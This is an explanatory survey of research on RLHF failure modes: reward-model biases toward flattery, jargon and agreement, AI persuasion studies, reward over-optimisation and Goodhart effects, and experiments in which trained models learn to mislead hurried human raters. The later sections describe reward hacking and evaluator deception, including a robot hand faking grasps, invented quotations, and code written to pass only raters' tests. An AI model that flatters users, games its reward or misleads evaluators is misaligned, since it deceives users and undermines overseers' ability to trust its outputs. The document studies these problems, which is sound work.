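A reward model learns from people's choices, but it can end up with preferences those people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of responses that were as similar as possible except for one feature. They used a language model to make responses longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then compared the choices of four reward models with those of human raters. For each feature, the raters judged 100 pairs, with three people judging each pair.

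The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. They scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so there was little disagreement there. Across all five features, people slightly disliked the features when they appeared on their own (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of the feature and people's choices), while the reward models clearly favoured them (+0.36).

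Part of the explanation is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, raters preferred that response 54.4% of the time. Raters may have liked the expertise that came with the technical terms, while the reward model learned to reward the terms themselves.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three commercial language models to judge the pairs directly. They picked the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. So replacing human raters with AI feedback could make sycophancy worse.

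Some of the features that raise a reward model's score are trivial. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can affect the score.

Length is an older and better-known case. Singhal and others, cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, found that the length of responses correlated with people's preferences in training datasets. Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer, which averaged 477 words.

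The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the correct and wrong answers were similar in length, but it usually picked the correct answer once that answer was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one.

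Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. They added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct and incorrect answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A well-designed reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Instead, all five reward models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. This matches the tax example, where hedging lowers the score whether or not the doubt is justified.

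One test of sycophancy used only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. Adding a user's wrong suggestion to the question made the reward models prefer that wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Ignorance can't fully explain this, since the same model had already picked the right answer. Agreement with the user seems to raise an answer's score separately from correctness, sometimes by enough to outweigh it.

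Sycophancy was also harder to remove. For each bias, the researchers looked for a corresponding direction in the reward model's internal activations, then subtracted it. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of overall accuracy. But they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They mostly tested questions with known answers, so these biases may be stronger or weaker when the user wants advice or an explanation.

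### Does persuasion need falsehood?

People can prefer an answer without believing it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured belief directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 19 language models to try to persuade almost 77,000 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation, then used AI to fact-check more than 466,000 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, the AI's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

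The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

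About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time with other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive set-ups made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all set-ups.

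One part of the study closely resembles the reward-model training described earlier. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had a chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one. This method, best-of-N with persuasion as the reward, made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for false claims, and the reward model was trained only on changes in opinion.

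The inaccuracy could have helped to persuade people, or it could have been a by-product of whatever did. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than when it was told to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, an analysis of all the conditions also found that, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state reliably and makes up the rest.

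A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Its four experiments involved almost 7,000 people. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, but the AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

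The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. But across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor (R² = 0.75).

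People could barely tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In terms of the tax example, these people were checking almost nothing, so a false claim brought about as much reward as a true one and could be easier to produce. Both sets of experiments suggest that inaccuracy accompanied the persuasion rather than causing it, but a model rewarded for persuading people would still have no reason to avoid false claims.

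These experiments measured people's opinions, not upvotes, but the two appear to be related. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI systems' responses, people's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. The large number of claims that changed people's minds also led them to rate the responses more highly.

Persuasion affected what people did as well as what they said. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something unrelated, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

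In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A rating given at the end of such a conversation would reflect a change of mind that mostly wore off within a year.

### When truth and persuasion coincide

False answers have no natural advantage over true ones. A true answer can be just as confident, detailed and well organised, and it does better whenever somebody checks. In the misconceptions experiment, an explained correction usually beat a sycophantic reply. In the 2025 persuasion study, among models given the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

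True answers score well when raters can easily check them. A programmer can run code in seconds, and a rater can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Citations also make checking easier, but only if raters open them. Otherwise, citations can make an answer look correct even when it is wrong.

An informed rater can often recognise an error without looking anything up. Crowdworkers identified the truth more reliably when the misconception was easy. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This difference is modest, and it reflects the AI's advantage in persuasion rather than people's ability to spot false claims.

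An opponent that points out errors can do the most time-consuming part of the rater's checking. Suppose a second model replies to the tax answer by quoting the rule that excludes desks. The rater now has to read one paragraph instead of finding it, so a wrong answer is more likely to lose even though the rater knows no more about tax than before. Participants in the persuasion experiments heard only one side, so the results may overstate how well inaccurate claims would do if someone challenged them.

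A second model that argues against an answer helps only if the rater can tell a sound objection from a bogus one. The model can attack a correct answer by confidently citing an invented rule, and a rater who can't spot the invention must again judge by how convincing each side sounds. Sharma and colleagues mention debate between models as a possible remedy for sycophancy but did not test it. Its success would depend on whether it is easier to expose a false claim than to cast doubt on a true one.

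## How does training turn a slight bias in raters into a strong habit in the model?

Suppose users state a false belief, and raters choose the reply that agrees over the reply that corrects it 62% of the time. A model trained on these ratings can end up agreeing in 83% of cases or more, even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly.

### How training reweights responses

Shapira and colleagues start from the known solution to the training objective, which trades average reward against distance from the base policy. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each response y the probability

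$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where r(y) is the learned reward, β is the optimisation pressure, and Z is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the training objective for any policy π as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

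The left-hand term is the same for every policy. The right-hand term is a penalty that disappears only when π is identical to π*.

Training multiplies the base probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If raters prefer agreeing replies to correcting ones 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.5. At β = 2, each agreeing reply gets $e^{1}$ = 2.72 times the weight of a correcting one. If the base policy agrees in 40 cases out of 100, the weights become 109 for agreeing and 60 for correcting, so the trained policy agrees 64% of the time.

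| β | Relative weight of the favoured reply | Agreement if raters favour agreeing | Agreement if raters favour correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 52% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 64% | 20% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 83% | 8% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 97% | 1% |

In the right-hand column, the raters have an equally slight preference for corrections, and the same training gives the model a strong habit of correcting people. This amplification lets RLHF turn modest preferences for clear or accurate answers into reliable behaviour, and it strengthens a bias just as effectively.

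The objective does not reward the policy for matching the raters' 62%. If the base policy agreed half the time, β = 1 would happen to reproduce that figure, and any higher β would exaggerate it.

### Which behaviours grow

The same formula predicts what happens to any behaviour, such as agreeing, joking or using bullet points. Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, the behaviour's frequency is the average of g under the base policy. After training, it is the average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy, divided by Z. Since Z is itself the average of $e^{\beta r}$, subtracting one frequency from the other gives

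$$\text{change} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

with every average taken over the base policy's responses. The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A behaviour therefore grows exactly when the responses that show it carry more weight, on average, than those that don't. Raters need not like the behaviour for its own sake. If they reward detail, and the base policy's agreeing replies happen to be more detailed than its corrections, agreement will grow too.

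When the behaviour is either present or absent, the formula becomes

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here p is how often the base policy shows the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of responses with and without it. In the example at β = 2, the increase is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 / 1.69, or 24 percentage points, so agreement rises from 40% to 64%.

The factor p(1−p) is close to zero when the base policy nearly always does the same thing. With the same raters and reward gap, a model that is confident in the right answer and agrees with the user's mistake only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds at moderate β, but at β = 10 the same model would agree 60% of the time. Reweighting is certain not to amplify a behaviour only if the base policy never shows it.

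When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to 1 + βr, so the direction of change depends only on whether agreeing or correcting replies have the higher average reward. At higher β, the kind of reply with the higher average reward may not be the kind that becomes more common.

### When rare responses change the direction

In one of the paper's constructions, agreement first rises and then falls as β increases. Every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1. Of the correcting replies, 95% get 0, but 5% are so well put that they get 3. The average reward favours agreement, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 40% to 48%. At β = 2, each excellent correction has a weight of $e^6$, about 403, compared with 7.4 for an agreeing reply, so agreement falls to 19%.

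Strong training can increase sycophancy even when corrections earn a higher reward on average. This can happen when a few flattering replies score extremely high, because stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies and less to typical ones.

A majority preference among raters doesn't determine whether training increases agreement either. In the example with the excellent corrections, raters would choose the agreeing reply in 70% of comparisons, but strong training still reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that a majority preference can also fail to predict the effect of weak training. For instance, 85% of agreeing replies might beat corrections 62% of the time, while the other 15% endorse something so dangerous that they win only 2% of the time. Raters then favour agreement in 53% of comparisons, but the dangerous replies' very low rewards pull the average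 for agreeing replies below that for corrections. Very weak training would therefore reduce agreement slightly. By β = 2, training would have nearly eliminated the dangerous replies, and the milder ones would have raised agreement to 61%.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. It multiplies each response's probability by a weight of N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. With N = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as common, and one at the median almost disappears. As before, a behaviour becomes more common if its covariance with the weight is positive, and less common if it is negative. The weight depends only on how a response ranks, so no response can become more than N times as common, however high its reward.

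Including users from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove the bias, because the raters in these examples favour agreement with whatever the user believes. On the same question, "yes" can earn a higher reward with one user and "no" with another.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

To measure how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used questions with known answers from the sycophancy tests of Sharma, Tong and colleagues. In these tests, a user either suggests a wrong answer (for example, that muscle turns into fat without exercise) or challenges the model's first answer.

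For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones by giving a model different hidden instructions. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer, and it was similar for all the reward models regardless of size. The correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, which fits the earlier finding that raters usually preferred the truth when somebody explained it.

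The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model's responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as predicted. Some of this match was almost guaranteed, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the responses. The result is still informative because a gap measured on one model's replies also predicted the direction of change for another model.

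In another comparison, the version of a model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only one pair of models.

Style may explain part of the gap. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident replies, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. They also studied public reward models, while companies often use much larger private ones. The mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum, and errors in real reward models create a separate problem.

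### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In the examples so far, the reward model has accurately summarised what raters prefer. If it contains errors, training amplifies those too. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which further gains in the learned reward make the true result worse.

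A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward can look sound before training and fail during it. The base policy gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the bad answer contains something that the reward model wrongly scores highly. With rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

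| β | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A developer who tested this reward model on the base policy's answers would find it nearly always right, because 98% of those answers are good or mediocre and the reward model ranks these correctly. Training first improves quality by replacing mediocre answers with good ones. It then replaces good answers with bad ones, while the average reward keeps rising.

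Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured curves of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used its scores to pick the winners of 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on these comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked how the results scored on the original "gold" model.

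The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gold scores closely followed

$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a reflects the initial gain and b how quickly the gain fades. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to an N of about 147, and it is back to its starting level at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for N up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

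Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Penalising KL divergence worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

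Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions with the same spread, half of any gain in the learned reward is real, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, where optimisation takes the policy beyond the kinds of responses in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

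### How far is it safe to optimise?

The gold scores in that study improved with more comparisons, but not according to a clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

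Once the distance from the base policy, K, exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and doubling the gain achievable with a thousand would take a trillion.

The experiments testing the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The proof of the formula assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other's, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models do generalise between similar answers, so the close fit in the experiments supports the formula better than the proof does.

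Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising because this raised its reward, until the training run collapsed.

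*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with an automated proxy reward. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% as the proxy reward rose. The experiment shows that optimisation can quickly make answers look more expert while making them less accurate. No person rated these answers, so it doesn't show that lawyers or clients would have approved of them.

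### When a few errors are enormous

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent such failures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. The paper treats the learned reward as true value plus error. The error is *light-tailed* if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, as in a normal distribution. It is *heavy-tailed* if that probability falls more slowly, as with financial returns, where a single day can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

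A reward model might overrate one in every 100 million of the base policy's responses by 10,000 points. A new policy could then copy the base policy 99.9% of the time and write one of these overrated responses the other 0.1%. Its average reward would be about 10 points higher, but a KL penalty would hardly affect it, because its behaviour is almost unchanged and its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.01. Users would see no improvement, since 999 in 1,000 replies would be the same as before and the other would be no better than average.

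If the errors had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 10,000-point error would be so improbable that producing it 0.1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 50,000, which is more than any developer would allow. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no gain in value. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily high value.

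They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of more than 13. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, so it can't rule out extreme errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that commonly used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its experiments had to add extreme errors artificially to test a different penalty against them.

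Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, which is surprising if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors are not independent of value. The features that a reward model overrates, such as endless apologies, may make answers worse. Even errors that average out to zero can favor worse answers. If a reward model judges excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

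### Flawed reward models and flawed preferences

Over-optimisation and the amplification of rater bias both push a model towards bad answers, but over-optimisation happens because the reward model is wrong about what people prefer, whereas in the 62% example the reward model is exactly right and the preference itself is biased. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only errors in the reward model. They treated their gold model as correct by definition, so they couldn't detect ratings that failed to reflect what people really wanted.

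A developer can tell whether the fault lies in the reward model or in the raters' preferences by asking people to rate the new model's answers. If the learned reward has gone up but people like the answers less, the reward model is at fault, as it would be with the apologising model. If people like the answers more but the answers are less accurate, the fault is in the raters' preferences. This would be the case with the sycophantic model. Raters would favour its replies at every β, so their ratings would give the developer no reason to stop.

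Collecting more comparisons, using larger reward models and retraining on fresh ratings all reduce errors in the learned reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports, however, that each round of retraining brings a smaller improvement. None of these methods corrects a bias that raters share. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose changing the reward by subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs.

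Overlong answers can come from both the raters' bias and the reward model's errors. A model that writes somewhat too much may be giving raters what they like. If training continues until the answers are longer than any rater would want, the reward model has kept rewarding length past the point where raters prefer it. New ratings would show that the answers had become too long for raters, but not whether the raters were right to prefer long answers in the first place.

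## Do models trained on annotators' ratings learn to mislead them?

Researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators.

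This behavior didn't require a plan. An agent in training tries many movements, and the ones that raters approve of become more common. A flat video shows little depth, so a hand in front of the object could earn the same approval as a hand around it, and getting in front of it is surely easier. The same process can lead a language model to mislead raters without anything like an intention to.

More ratings probably wouldn't have helped with the robot hand, because new raters would have seen the same picture. Christiano and colleagues had to change the scene itself, adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. They also describe a failure that came from when they collected the ratings. If they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and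 kept repeating the same long volley. Raters could easily see that this was bad play, so ratings collected during training could correct it.

### Splitting up a rise in approval

When raters approve of a language model's answers more often after training, the answers may have improved, or the wrong ones may have become harder to spot. Researchers can separate the two by using questions with known answers. Here are invented results for 100 answers before training and 100 after:

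| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 52 |
| Right answers that raters approve | 40 (80%) | 44 (85%) |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 48 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 20 (40%) | 31 (65%) |
| All approved answers | 60 | 75 |

Training raises approval by 15 points, but only two more answers in 100 are right. Before training, raters approved 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so turning two wrong answers into right ones adds 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8 points. Raters also approve right answers more often after training. At the old rate they would have approved 41.6 of the 52 right answers, but they approve 44, which adds 2.4 points. The remaining 11.8 points come from wrong answers. Raters would have approved 19.2 of the 48 at the old rate, but they approve 31.

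In general, let p be the share of right answers, t the approval rate for right answers and f the false positive rate, with subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training. Then

$$\text{change in approval} = (p_1 - p_0)(t_0 - f_0) + p_1(t_1 - t_0) + (1 - p_1)(f_1 - f_0)$$

The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. Using the new approval rates to value the two extra right answers gives 0.4, 2.3 and 12.3 points instead, which leads to the same conclusion.

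A higher approval rate for right answers can be a real improvement, because a clearer explanation helps people recognise that an answer is right. The false positive rate can rise even if no wrong answer becomes more convincing. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong answers contain blatant errors that no rater approves, and the other 25 contain subtle errors that raters approve 80% of the time. The false positive rate is 40%. If training fixes only the blatant errors, the rate doubles to 80%. To rule this out, researchers have to compare wrong answers to the same questions before and after training.

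### An experiment with raters in a hurry

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took these measurements with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In earlier studies, researchers had produced misleading models by prompting or training them to misbehave. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models would mislead people when nobody had asked them to.

They used two tasks. QuALITY is a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words). For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

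For the reading task, they trained one policy with a general reward model and another with a task-specific one. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

No large collection of human ratings existed for the programming task, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule to imitate raters. Because their raters in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, the rule rewarded a program for passing the two easiest official tests. The rule's results correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). The rule seems to imitate raters well, but this part of the training used no human ratings.

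The base policies each had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To judge the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from before or after training.

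| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of outputs that raters misjudged | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the disappearance of blatant errors can't explain why the rates rose. After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

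Wen and colleagues don't split the rise in approval as in the example above, but their figures allow a rough version. Raters make two kinds of mistake, which are approving a wrong output and rejecting a right one. Adding the approval rate to the error rate therefore counts every approved wrong output twice and every right output once. If the number of right outputs stays the same, half of the total change in these two rates is the change in approved wrong outputs:

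| | Change in approved wrong outputs, per 100 | Change in approved right outputs, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Reading, task-specific | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programming | +14.4 | about 0 |

Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, raters even approved fewer right answers than before. If correctness rose slightly, the overall result would be much the same, because each point of increase would move half a point from the left column to the right.

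Error rates rose for 71% of the readers in one reading experiment, 76% in the other, and 90% of the programmers, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible raters. There were only ten programmers, and their result just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.049). Carelessness doesn't explain the rise either, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

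The time limit matters a lot, though. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one of these passages, so the readers had to rely on the model's account of it. Wen and colleagues argue that the ratings developers collect are similarly hurried. They add that developers who spot-check a few answers also have limited time, so they may not notice the problem.

### How the wrong answers won approval

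The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence became more convincing. Before training, it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. When asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, the trained model picked the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations about how many billions open access would add to national economies. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

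The trained model could also mislead raters with real evidence. In one story, beings called Belphins are robots, but the model quoted selected lines to argue that they were aliens. A rater who looked up those lines would have found them and might have felt reassured. The trained model also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched to the other answer partway through, which exposed the flaw in its argument. The trained model's reasoning errors were subtler.

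In the programming task, wrong programs often passed every test the raters thought of. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its rater wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, yet it passed all of the rater's tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branching. Raters therefore depended more on their tests, the weakest part of their checking. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes raters tend to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

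The reward could have produced this, since a program earned full reward for passing two easy tests, regardless of how it did on the other thirty or so. The loss of readability is more surprising, because nothing in the rule rewarded messy code.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness rose and the false positive rate increased much less than before. In the reading task, this reward didn't depend on the quality of the argument, so the arguments were often unconvincing and raters tended to answer that they were unsure. In the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence was better justified. So the training code could improve correctness when correctness was rewarded, and the misleading behaviour depended on the flaws in the original reward. But the comparison doesn't show which flaw was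 responsible.

They also tested whether a model's internal activations reveal that its code is flawed. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and a detector that read its activations scored 99.3% at identifying the flawed programs, where guessing would score 50%. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward. Perhaps the detector works when a model writes bad code on cue because the activations contain some sign of the cue, and there is no such sign when a model fails to solve a problem.

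### Training on stories with most of the text missing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading experiment as a first step toward extending this research. In their version too, the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, whatever the question.

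This made them look more closely at the code, and they found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, and for about 86–88% of the examples its answer was no. That figure is one language model's estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the task to be fair. The policy had to choose between two options with most of the story missing, so it could usually only guess.

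The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was accurate or invented. The original paper barely mentions this. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's, so readers can't tell from the table whether either model received the story.

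These two problems do different things to training:

| | The reward model doesn't see the story | The reward model sees the story |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy sees a fragment** | It mostly guesses, and guessing right earns nothing extra | It mostly guesses, but guessing right can earn more |
| **The policy sees the whole story** | It can answer correctly, but this earns nothing extra | It can answer correctly, and this can earn more |

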